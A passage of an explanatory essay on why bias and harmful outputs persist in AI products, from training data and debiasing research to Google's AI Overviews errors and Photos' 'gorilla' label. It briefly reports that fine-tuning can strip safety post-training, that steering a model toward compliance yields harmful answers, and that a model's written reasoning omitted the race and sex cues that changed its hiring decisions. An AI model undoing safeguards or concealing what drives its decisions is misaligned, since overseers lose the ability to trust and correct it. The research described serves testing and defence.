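# Why bias and harmful outputs are hard to fix in large AI products: evidence from inside technology companies

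## How a large AI product is built, changed and checked

Search engines, social-media feeds, photo apps, advertising systems and chatbots run largely on machine-learning models, which are programs that get most of their behaviour from examples rather than from rules engineers wrote. Google, Twitter, Meta, xAI and OpenAI have all released such products that insulted, misled or harmed people. Their staff were skilled and often willing to repair the damage, but the repairs were often incomplete, partly because of how the models work and partly because of how companies decide what to release.

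Bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats or portrays groups of people, or a systematic slant in its output. A harmful output is a label, ranking, text or image that injures, demeans or dangerously misleads someone. An insulting photo label applied mostly to one ethnic group is both. A chatbot that gives everyone the same dangerous medical advice is harmful without being biased, and a hiring program that scores women slightly lower is biased even though no single score looks wrong. The distinction matters for repair because one screenshot is enough to prove a harmful output, while detecting bias often requires comparing thousands of decisions and knowing which group each person belongs to.

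Products also differ in their output. A classifier is a model that sorts items into categories, such as hate speech or not. It gives each item a score, and the company chooses the threshold above which it acts. A lower threshold catches more real hate speech but also more innocent posts (engineers track these two effects as recall and precision). A ranking system scores items in a similar way and puts them in order. Chatbots and image generators compose something new each time. Staff can read through a photo app's whole list of labels and delete an entry, but they cannot read through everything a chatbot might write.

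### Seven places to intervene

A model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts them a little at a time until the model's outputs fit the examples. Engineers can alter the result at seven points, from changing the training examples to removing the whole feature.

Developers can start with the training data by deleting examples, adding missing ones, or counting rare ones more heavily. Vanian (2018), in *Unmasking A.I.'s Bias Problem*, describes Amazon testing the last method on a system for spotting rotten fruit, because its photo library had too few bad strawberries. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, deleted texts related to dangerous biology before training several language models, and the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data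 filtering*, tested filtering on medicine. In their largest models, it held back the learning of medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have.

The filter has to run before training, so a company that finds the fault in a finished product needs a new model to benefit. O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it in the prompt. Slanted portrayals of women are also harder to filter than biology or medicine, because they appear in novels, news and job adverts alike and have no specialist vocabulary to search for. More balanced data may not be enough either. *Why eliminating A.I. bias is harder than it seems* (Kahn, 2022) describes a study of software that classified brain scans. Researchers trained it only on scans of Black Americans, and it still did worse on Black patients than the standard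 version did on white ones. They suspected the calibration of the scanners and the accepted map of brain regions, because earlier scientists had developed both mainly using white patients.

The training objective is the quantity that a model is trained to increase or decrease. In a feed, it is usually some form of engagement, such as clicks, views or replies. X, formerly Twitter, released new feed code in January 2026, according to the trade site PPC Land. The code's documentation, xAI's *x-algorithm*, says that a post's final score is a weighted combination of predicted engagements and that the company has removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". Engineers therefore have few rules to edit when the feed promotes the wrong posts. Engagement is a stand-in for what people want, and *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues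 that it is an imperfect one, because fast emotional reactions produce a disproportionate share of the clicks. Changing the objective requires another round of training and may reduce engagement. However much a company spends, the new objective will also be a stand-in, because benefit and harm to a person can't be measured directly.

After a chatbot's language model has made its first pass over a huge body of text, it goes through a further stage called post-training, which shapes how it answers. Engineers show it example answers, then let it write its own and grade them with reward signals, scores that make some kinds of answer more likely and others less. This costs far less than starting over, though every change still needs a training run and fresh tests. But the effects of a change can spread beyond where it was applied. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a harmless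 example. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, and the reward signal for its playful style favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Mentions also rose in training samples without the personality, where the reward did not apply, at nearly the same relative rate as in samples with it. OpenAI's explanation is that later training reused answers the model had written, including some that mentioned goblins.

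Post-training can also make only shallow changes to what the model learned before. According to O'Brien and colleagues, people who download a model can consistently undo existing post-training safeguards within several hundred steps of further training.

The easiest way to change a model's behaviour is to edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company gives the model before the user's message. Staff can rewrite it in minutes without training anything, but an instruction that works in a test may fail in use. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) describes an experiment in which commercial and open models screened job applicants, with a warning against discrimination in every prompt. With bare résumés, the warning nearly eliminated the gaps between groups. When the prompts also included details a real employer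 would supply, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, or an order to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black over white and female over male candidates. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports a similar failure with Japanese résumés, where five models still favoured women despite an explicit instruction to disregard name and gender.

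Input and output filters are separate classifiers that check messages to and from the model and block any that score above a threshold. A company can add one without changing the model, but it adds some computing to every message and regularly blocks harmless ones. Filters also flag text about some groups more often than others. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran web sentences through four filters that developers use to clean training data and three that guard chatbots. Among sentences that at least one of the data filters had flagged, Meta's Llama-Guard also flagged 30.1% of those mentioning women and 19.4% of those mentioning men. For transgender and cisgender people, the figures were 38.1% and 21.5%. The four data filters all passed 2,948 sentences that another chatbot filter classed as toxic or demeaning. Two student annotators would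 have kept about 90% of the flagged text in a sample of 500, but the researchers had deliberately included many disputed cases, so the figure for all flagged text could well be lower.

Filters also miss some bias, however accurate they are, because they check one item at a time. If a hiring tool scores women two points too low, no individual score contains anything to block.

Product design covers what the feature is for, who can use it and what happens by default. When Facebook could not reliably separate false news from true, one of its proposed remedies, according to Vanian, was to show less news of any kind and more baby pictures. Defaults matter because people tend not to change them. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, its programming assistant, in March 2026 to shorten waiting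 times, and users complained that it had become less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most users kept the new default, and in April the company restored the old one. Design changes make a product less convenient or reduce its use, and they don't change the model, so a fault that no longer appears on one screen may appear on another.

Finally, a company can withdraw a model or feature. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in March 2016, less than 24 hours after launch, because pranksters had taught it to post racist abuse. Withdrawal is fast, but people who had a good use for the feature lose it too. A company also can't recall a model once the public has downloaded its weights. Even when withdrawal is possible, it may not remove the cause of the problem. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins became rarer in the model then in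 use. The next model, GPT-5.5, never had the personality, but its training had begun before anyone found the root cause. The mentions of goblins returned, and OpenAI resorted to adding an instruction to the prompt.

### Why nobody can debug a model like ordinary code

Claude Code also had a conventional bug that spring. Engineers had meant the program to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after an hour of inactivity. Instead, it cleared the reasoning on every turn from then on, which made the assistant forgetful. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause, but it was a faulty piece of code, and correcting it fixed the problem.

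A model's weights contain no single faulty line that engineers can fix. Thousands or millions of weights contribute to any one answer, and each also contributes to many others. Engineers can often discover which reward or data encouraged a habit, as OpenAI did with the goblins, but that tells them what to change in the next round of training, not which weights to correct in the present model.

Researchers often find that a feature such as toxicity corresponds to a direction in the space of a model's internal values. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that when a model has more features than dimensions, these directions cannot all be independent. With $N$ features in $M$ dimensions, and $N$ larger than $M$, at least one pair must overlap by $\sqrt{(N-M)/((N-1)M)}$ or more, on a scale where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. For twelve features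 in four dimensions, that minimum is 0.43. An engineer who adjusts one feature therefore also changes the features that overlap with it.

The same researchers then trained small language models with varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. Models trained with more 4chan text were more toxic before any correction, but they also represented toxicity more distinctly, so steering them away from it afterwards worked better, up to a point. Deleting offensive data can therefore make later correction harder. The models had a billion weights, far fewer than commercial chatbots have, and the finding may not carry over to larger models.

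*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) measured how often debiasing has side effects. In 160 experiments, four debiasing techniques were applied to ten open models to reduce bias about gender, race, religion or profession. Models scored higher for being both coherent and free of stereotype. Scores improved significantly on the targeted bias in 20.6% of cases, and got significantly worse in 31.5% of the checks on untargeted biases. Here too the models were small, with one to seven billion weights, and the smaller ones generally lost more coherence, so the rates for a commercial product could be better.

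Targeted repair can work. Karvonen and Marks located the directions for race and gender in four open models and, while the models ran, moved the internal values along those directions to the midpoint between the groups. Hiring gaps that had reached 11% fell below 2.5%, and scores on a test of general knowledge dropped by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. They did not check age, disability or other kinds of bias, and Chand and colleagues found the damage in biases that had not been targeted.

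### Proxies: Amazon's hiring tool

An older case shows how a bias can remain after its visible cause is removed. From 2014, a team at Amazon built an experimental program to rate job applicants from one to five stars. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, is based on accounts from five people familiar with the work. The team trained its models on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. By 2015, the company had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The program marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", and graduates of two women's colleges.

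Amazon's engineers neutralised those particular terms, but they could not guarantee that the models wouldn't use other proxies for an applicant's sex. A proxy is a measurable feature that stands in for another one, and the models could draw on some 50,000 résumé terms. One source told Reuters that they favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Someone listing words that reveal an applicant's sex would be unlikely to include these verbs.

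The program was biased and also recommended unqualified people, almost at random. Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. The company said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations.

Current language models also respond to proxies. When Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network, the models favoured applicants linked to historically Black colleges. In a related test, Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 résumés when the signalled race or sex changed, but its written reasoning mentioned neither race nor sex.

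### From candidate to launch

Several groups of staff work on a release. Product managers and engineers are responsible for the feature and its targets. Researchers train the model and build many of the tests, policy staff write the rules on what it may show, and a safety team, whose name varies by company, looks for harms and ways to prevent them. Lawyers are usually involved too. In 2016, Microsoft set up a standing group called Aether, which brought together engineering, research, policy and legal teams to discuss such questions, including bias.

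Companies normally start testing a new version with offline evaluation, which uses a fixed set of prompts or examples before any user sees the product. These tests are quick and repeatable, but they cover only what somebody thought to include. Anthropic spent several weeks testing an added line in Claude Code's system prompt that limited the length of answers, and saw no decline. After release, a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the line.

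Expert testers then use the product by hand. Some try to provoke harmful outputs, which the industry calls red-teaming, and others judge whether the behaviour seems right, which is harder to quantify. Next, the company runs an A/B test, comparing the behaviour of users who get the new version with that of users who keep the old one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes roughly this sequence for ChatGPT. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that such experiments typically last one to two weeks on social platforms. Some teams also keep a group of users on the old version for six to twelve months, but everyone else already has the new one by the time those results are in. A harm that builds slowly, or affects one user in ten thousand, barely changes a two-week average.

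The launch decision draws on all of this, but only some tests and objections are launch-blocking, meaning that they can stop a release on their own. The rest are advice, and whoever decides may weigh a tester's unease against a measured rise in use and launch anyway.

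## How scale turns rare failures into frequent ones: Google's AI Overviews

Del Harvey ran Twitter's trust and safety team in 2014, when people were posting more than 500 million tweets a day. Almost all were harmless, but in the conference talk *Protecting Twitter users (sometimes from themselves)*, Harvey (2014) said that at that volume a one-in-a-million chance "happens 500 times a day". Even if 99.999% of tweets posed no risk to anyone, the rest would come to about 150,000 a month.

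If a product handles $N$ messages and each has a probability $p$ of producing a failure, the expected number of failures is $N \times p$. The chance of at least one is $1-(1-p)^N$. If a fault affects one message in a million, a test of 1,000 messages has a 0.1% chance of triggering it. After a million messages the chance is 63%, and after 500 million a failure is practically certain. The second formula assumes that messages fail independently, which isn't quite true because faults tend to cluster in particular kinds of question. The expected number doesn't depend on independence, as long as $p$ is the average probability over all messages.

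Growth can also cancel out improvement. Twitter's volume rose from about 2 million tweets a day in January 2009 to over 500 million in January 2014. If its staff had made each tweet 99% less likely to do harm over those five years, there would still have been two and a half times as many harmful tweets a day in 2014 as in 2009.

### What a clean test shows

Before a release, engineers can try only a small fraction of the messages that users will send. Suppose they run 3,000 prompts and see no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^{3000}$, which drops to 5% when $p$ is about 0.001. At 95% confidence, they can conclude only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A chatbot that answers 100 million messages a day could pass this test and still fail up to 100,000 times a day. To rule out a rate above one in a million, the engineers would need to run about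 3 million prompts with no failures, and they would have to judge every answer correctly.

An A/B test uses real traffic, so finding enough messages is easier. Say that 0.01% of answers are harmful in the old version and 0.02% in the new one. For an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs this many messages in each arm of the trial:

$$n \approx (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

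With $p_1 = 0.0001$ and $p_2 = 0.0002$, that is roughly 235,000 messages per version. The old version would give only about 24 harmful answers and the new one about 47, and in a smaller sample chance could easily hide the difference. A large product collects that many messages quickly, but labelling both sets at 30 seconds per message would take one person about two years of full-time work.

### How an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms

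Companies can leave the labelling to classifiers, but these do badly with rare events. OpenAI has estimated that users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages. If harmful messages were equally rare, a million messages would include 100 harmful ones. A classifier that caught 99% of harmful messages and wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless ones would catch 99 of them, but it would also flag 9,999 harmless messages, so only about 1% of the flagged messages would be harmful.

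| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 10,000 to one, so even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, the classifier flags about 100 harmless messages for each harmful one. It catches 99% of harmful messages (its recall), but just under 1% of the messages it flags are harmful (its precision). For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.01%. Raising the threshold lowers that rate but also lowers recall.

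How much this matters depends on what the company does with flagged messages. If it blocks them all, it interrupts 100 harmless exchanges for each harmful one it stops. If human reviewers check them instead, they read only 1% of the traffic, but on a service with a billion messages a day, that is still 10 million messages.

False alarms also make A/B tests less sensitive. If the share of harmful answers doubles from 0.01% to 0.02%, the share this classifier flags rises only from 1.010% to 1.020%. To detect a change that small, the company would need about 16 million messages in each arm of the test, 70 times as many as it would need with correct labels.

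Human reviewers can't always tell either, because they often lack the context. Harvey gave the example of an account that sends many people the same message and link. It may belong to someone stealing passwords, or to a bystander who has filmed a police officer beating a peaceful protester. Harvey also described a danger that Twitter could address without judging individual posts. Phones often save a photo's location, which could lead a stalker to someone's home, so Twitter stripped the location data from all photos when it introduced them. That rule works as well for a billion photos as for a thousand, but insults and bad advice contain no comparable data that engineers can remove.

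### Forecasting failures before release

Testers can learn more from a limited number of prompts if they measure how close each one came to producing a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them researchers at Anthropic, developed a way to do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025).

A chatbot's answers vary between attempts because the software chooses words partly at random. A prompt that gets a refusal on the first try may get a harmful answer on the thousandth. Jones and colleagues use the term "elicitation probability" for the chance that a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour. This might be 1 in 100 for one prompt and 1 in 10 million for another. Testers who try each prompt once will probably not see the behaviour from either.

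The researchers then look only at the worst prompts. They convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which spreads out the very small values. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, implies that the top end of many distributions has a simple shape. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts that score above $\psi$, then for high scores its logarithm lies close to a straight line:

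$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after one of the standard distributions of extremes. The worst of $n$ prompts should have a score that about $1/n$ of all prompts exceed, so they extend the line to $S = 1/n$, read off the score and convert it back into a probability.

The risk can grow quickly. In an invented example, the worst of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 1 in $10^6$, and the worst of 1,000 has 1 in $10^4$, so the exponent shrinks by a third. If the line holds, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts. The worst of 10,000 prompts would produce the behaviour about once in 460 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. Engineers who tried each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

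To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write many prompts asking for instructions on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made predictions from a small sample of the prompts and compared them with the results for a much larger one. When they used 900 prompts to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of the predictions for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. For predictions about the worst prompt, the figure was 72% across all the sample sizes and models they tried. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. They also found that the total risk could be high even when no single prompt was especially dangerous, because many tiny probabilities added up.

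Even with a margin as wide as a factor of ten, the forecast can separate a model that will probably fail in its first week from one that probably won't. The assumption that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts is weaker, because, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge, attackers change their prompts in response to the model and people find new uses for it. The researchers also tested forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in prompts, and forecasting for the billions that a popular chatbot receives requires extrapolating further.

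In their main experiments, the researchers mostly calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence for each substance, because sampling enough answers to measure a tiny probability takes a lot of computation. But a model can give the same dangerous instructions in many other words. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a way to estimate the probability of any harmful answer, whatever its wording, with less computation.

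Angell and colleagues showed that testing a model once on each harmful request can miss many of the requests it will sometimes answer harmfully. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get round the safeguards. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once. When it answered each one 10,000 times, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

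To avoid sampling 10,000 times, they made an unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal values in a direction associated with compliance. The unsafe version gives harmful answers often, so a few hundred samples contain plenty of them. The researchers then correct for the change. If the unsafe version was 1,000 times more likely than the original to write a particular answer, that answer counts for only a thousandth. For $k$ sampled answers $x_i$, the estimated risk of a prompt is

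$$\hat{Q} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For a probability of around 1 in 10,000, 500 answers were enough.

The more efficient method also let Angell and colleagues test many wordings of the same request, and small changes in wording greatly affected the chance of a harmful answer. Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia, but a 19% chance for one paraphrase of it. A company that tests one wording therefore learns little about the others. But from 30% of the reworded requests, they could reliably predict the worst cases among the remaining 70%.

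The method requires access to a model's weights, so it suits the company that built the model better than outside auditors. It also relies on another AI model to judge which answers are harmful, and that model can be wrong. The researchers used small, ready-made sets of prompts rather than a realistic sample of what people ask. Both forecasting methods also need a definition of the failure before anyone can measure it, so someone testing a search engine for dangerous chemistry would not have been looking for bad advice about pizza.

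### Glue, rocks and questions that nobody had asked

In May 2024, Google began showing everyone in the United States AI Overviews, which are summaries written by a language model that appear above the ordinary search results. Within days, users were sharing absurd ones. One suggested mixing "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce" to keep cheese on a pizza (Fortune, 2024). Another said that eating the right rocks could be good for you because of the minerals. Many screenshots were fake, but Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* confirmed that Overviews were suggesting one to three rocks a day, and traced the idea to the satirical newspaper The Onion.

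In the blog post *AI Overviews*, Google's head of search, Liz Reid, explained how the answers had come about. Google's ranking system finds relevant web pages and the model summarizes them, with links, so an Overview doesn't rely only on what the model learned in training. Reid argued that Overviews therefore generally don't invent facts as chatbots do. Errors, she wrote, usually occur because the system has misinterpreted the question or the page, or because there are few good pages to use.

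Before the screenshots spread, hardly anyone had asked Google how many rocks to eat, and hardly any website discussed the question seriously. Google calls this a data void. One of the few relevant pages belonged to a geological software company, which had republished the satire. The ranking system found that page, and the model summarised it accurately and linked to it. The glue advice came from a discussion forum, where users post jokes as well as good first-hand information.

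Before launch, Google staff tried to provoke bad answers, evaluated samples of typical queries, and ran the feature on a share of live searches. A sample of typical queries is unlikely to contain a question that practically nobody asks, but billions of searches a day include a great many such questions, and each can lead to a different bad page. The failures then changed what people searched for. People who had seen the screenshots typed in the rock question, and some, according to Google, invented nonsensical searches to produce more errors. Forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues assume that failures don't change the queries in this way.

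Google said it had made more than a dozen technical improvements, intended to cover broad groups of queries rather than single ones. It got better at detecting nonsensical questions, drew less on satirical pages, and limited its use of content written by ordinary users where that content might give misleading advice. It also stopped showing Overviews for some kinds of queries where they weren't helping, and tightened the conditions for showing them on health queries. Most of these changes affect which pages the model can use and when an Overview appears, so Google could make them without training a new model.

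Reid also wrote that Google had found a content policy violation on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that produced an Overview. If a billion different queries a day produced one, that rate would allow up to 143 violations a day. But the rate includes only violations that Google found, so it depends on what share of them the company's checks catch, which Reid didn't report. It also counts each query once, however many people typed it. Most importantly, it covers only answers that are potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against Google's rules, so an ordinary error such as a wrong date wouldn't count. On accuracy, Google said only that Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, an older feature that displays an extract from one web page. It also said that people who used Overviews were more satisfied with their results.

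Fortune reported in June that AI Overviews still gave the glue answer. Data voids also remained, and people could create them on purpose. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post saying he had won a hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota, which he had made up. A day later, Google ranked him first among technology journalists known for eating hot dogs and cited the championship, according to The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. A Google spokesperson replied that most such examples were searches people wouldn't actually do. That is probably true of the hot-dog search, but a small company with few reviews leaves a similar gap, which someone could fill with false information to mislead its customers.

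### Removing health answers one query at a time

In January 2026 the Guardian reported that AI Overviews had given people misleading health information. For questions about liver blood tests, they listed many numbers with little context and didn't account for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Someone with liver disease might mistake a bad result for a normal one and put off seeing a doctor. Google then removed the Overviews for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and for the same question about liver function tests, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026).

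Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) pointed out that Google had removed Overviews for specific phrases, not for health searches as a whole. The news site Storyboard18 reported that reworded questions still brought up Overviews at first, though checks some hours later found none. Deleting answers this way is quick and doesn't affect other searches, but somebody has to notice each bad answer, and people can ask about a blood test in many ways.

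Google disputed part of the criticism. Its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many instances the information "was not inaccurate" and that high-quality websites supported it. Both sides could be right, because a normal range can be correct as printed and still mislead a patient whose normal range is different. Neither a test that compares the answer with its source nor a filter for dangerous advice would flag such an answer.

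Google is more cautious about some subjects than others. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) tested 55,393 trending American queries on Google between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Overviews appeared for 13.7% of all queries, 7.5% of those about politics and 26.6% of those about health. The health figure is rough because the sample contained only 278 health queries, but Google evidently treated health differently from politics. Overviews were not clearly more faithful to their sources on the subjects where they appeared less often.

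### How many wrong answers a day

The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to measure how often AI Overviews are right. Oumi used 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, a test of factual accuracy created by OpenAI. Overviews answered 85% of them correctly in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model, so the error rate fell by two-fifths. Google now handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, according to internal company data cited in Search Engine Land's *Google now sees more than 5 trillion searches per year* (2025). The newspaper multiplied the error rate by the number of searches to estimate that Overviews give tens of millions of wrong answers an hour.

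That calculation treats every search as if it produced an Overview. Chandler (2026), in *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, gives up to 225 billion false summaries a year, which is what the same error rate yields if half of all searches produce one. Xu and colleagues measured a much lower share. The total changes a good deal with these assumptions:

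| Share of searches with an Overview | Share of Overviews that are wrong | Wrong answers a year | Wrong answers a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9% (Oumi) | 450 billion | 1.2 billion |
| 50% | 9% (Oumi) | 225 billion | 620 million |
| 13.7% (Xu and colleagues) | 9% (Oumi) | 62 billion | 170 million |
| 13.7% (Xu and colleagues) | 1% (hypothetical) | 7 billion | 19 million |

The estimate of 170 million a day has the best evidence behind it but is still uncertain. Half of Xu and colleagues' queries were about sport, and trending queries may differ from ordinary ones. Overviews appeared on 64.7% of queries phrased as questions and only 9.5% of the others, so the overall share depends heavily on how many searches are phrased as questions. With 4,326 questions, chance alone would move Oumi's error rate by less than one percentage point, but the questions may not resemble real searches. Google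 made this objection and added that SimpleQA contains mistakes. Oumi also used an AI system to mark the answers, and that system can make mistakes. The last row of the table allows for these problems by assuming an error rate one ninth of Oumi's, at which 19 million people a day would still get a wrong answer.

The same numbers look modest for an individual user. Overviews have over 2.5 billion monthly users, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. If they appear on 13.7% of searches, the average user sees about 23 a month, and at Oumi's rate two of them are wrong. Many of those mistakes will be trivial, such as an Overview in Oumi's examples that put the opening of the Bob Marley Museum in 1987 instead of 1986. A wrong date like that breaks no content policy, which is why Google could truthfully report one violation in 7 million queries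 while an outside test found nine errors in 100.

A long answer gives the model more chances to be wrong. Xu and colleagues split 7,491 Overviews into 98,020 separate claims, about 13 per Overview, and had a language model compare each claim with the pages that the Overview cited. Human annotators checked 100 of its verdicts and agreed with 98. The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims. Most of these unsupported claims didn't appear in the cited pages at all, but 2.7% of all claims contradicted the cited pages, or roughly one claim for every three Overviews. Some of those claims may be true, since web pages can be wrong too.

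Choosing better sources, as Google promised to do in 2024, solves only part of the problem. The sites that Overviews cited were on average more credible than those in the ordinary results on the same page, but Xu and colleagues found that the quality of the sources had little to do with whether the summary matched them. For example, Oumi found an Overview that said there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, even though it linked to the Hall's website, which lists him as a member.

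The fine print under each Overview tells users to double-check the answer. Checking has become harder as accuracy has improved. In October 2025, 37% of the correct answers in Oumi's test linked to pages that didn't fully support them, and by February 2026 the share was 56%. Google may also be legally responsible for errors that users miss. In June 2026 a German court held the company liable for false answers in AI Overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*).

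## Google Photos: the label that was removed and not repaired

Google's removal of Overviews for particular health questions had a precedent in Google Photos, an app that stores pictures and labels their contents so that users can search for "beach" or "dog". On 28 June 2015, Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old web developer, was scrolling through his photos and saw that the app had begun sorting them into categories. It had correctly recognised his brother's graduation, according to WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015), but it had put pictures of Alciné and a friend, who are both Black, under the heading "Gorillas".

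Alciné posted a screenshot on Twitter and asked what sample images Google had used. CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans* reports that Yonatan Zunger, Google's chief architect of social products, replied about two hours later and asked for permission to examine the data in Alciné's account. Zunger wrote that the result was "100% Not OK". Alciné reported that two photos still came up in searches for "gorilla" and "gorillas", and Zunger passed them to the team. Business Insider's *A major flaw in Google's algorithm allegedly tagged two black people's faces* reproduces the exchange.

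Google said it was "appalled and genuinely sorry". An executive announced that the app would stop applying the label "gorilla" to groups of photos, according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023). The executive also promised longer-term work on "words to be careful about in photos of people" and on image recognition, including better recognition of dark-skinned faces. Removing the label took only days because engineers just had to stop the app from displaying one word.

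### What probably caused the error

The usual explanation is that Google trained the classifier on too few pictures of dark-skinned people. A classifier learns from examples what people look like, and if nearly all the people in those examples have light skin, it may treat light skin as a sign that a picture shows a person. Google's promise to get better at recognising dark-skinned faces suggests that the app was worse at recognising them, but doesn't establish why. In an essay two years later, after leaving Google, Zunger wrote that the training data had included people of all races and colours. It could have done so and still contained too few dark-skinned people. Zunger also pointed to photography's standards for a good picture, which he said still favour white faces.

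*Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, written by Kayser-Bril for the research group AlgorithmWatch, lists unbalanced data, prejudiced human labellers and models that don't optimise for fairness as possible causes of such errors. Kayser-Bril concludes that nobody outside the companies can say which of these was responsible without an independent audit.

Google may have missed the fault before release because its test photos included too few dark-skinned people. A small test can easily miss a rare error. Google later wrote in *Image equity* that imaging tools can be unfair to people of colour if nobody tests them on a diverse group, and that it "has struggled in this area in the past". But that post was about cameras that over-brighten skin or drain its colour, so it is only indirect evidence about the labels.

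The best measurements of this error come from CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with words. In *Evaluating CLIP* (2021), Agarwal and colleagues gave it photos of faces and a list of labels for people, to which they had added "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan". CLIP chose one of those four for 4.9% of the faces. The rate was 14.4% for the worst-affected racial group, which *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) identifies as Black people, and between 0 and 7.6% for the other six. An ordinary photo app would make the mistake far less often, because the researchers had put four animal labels on a short list. Still, the gap between groups makes it unlikely that the 2015 error was unique to Google.

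*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, reports that the model was most likely to pick an animal or crime-related label for people under 20. When the researchers added the label "child", those errors fell drastically. So engineers can prevent some errors by changing the list of labels, without retraining the model.

Another likely cause is that standard training treats every confusion as equally bad. For each example, the usual objective penalises an image classifier by

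$$L = -\log p_{\text{correct}}$$

where $p_{\text{correct}}$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If the model gives "person" a probability of 0.6, the penalty is 0.51, whether the remaining 0.4 goes to "dog" or to "gorilla". Zunger said that Google had also had problems with "people of all races being labelled as dogs", according to ANSA's *Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'* (2015). To the objective, the two mistakes are the same. To a Black user they are very different, because racists have compared Black people to apes for centuries, and nothing in a set of labelled photos conveys that history.

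Google hasn't published the objective it used for Photos in 2015, so this explanation is also an inference. However, the promised work on "words to be careful about" suggests that the engineers had not yet treated such words differently. They could have penalized some mistakes more heavily, but somebody would have had to think of each one in advance. Researchers now sometimes count these errors separately. For example, *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models* (2024) tests CLIP and a newer model on videos of people, using a standard list of 1,000 labels plus "people" and "face", and counts labels such as "gorilla" as harmful rather than merely wrong.

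### When deleting a label is cheaper than improving it

Suppose that a correct label is worth $b$ to the user and a wrong one does harm $c$. If the label has a probability $p$ of being right, showing it does more good than harm only when $pb > (1-p)c$, which means

$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

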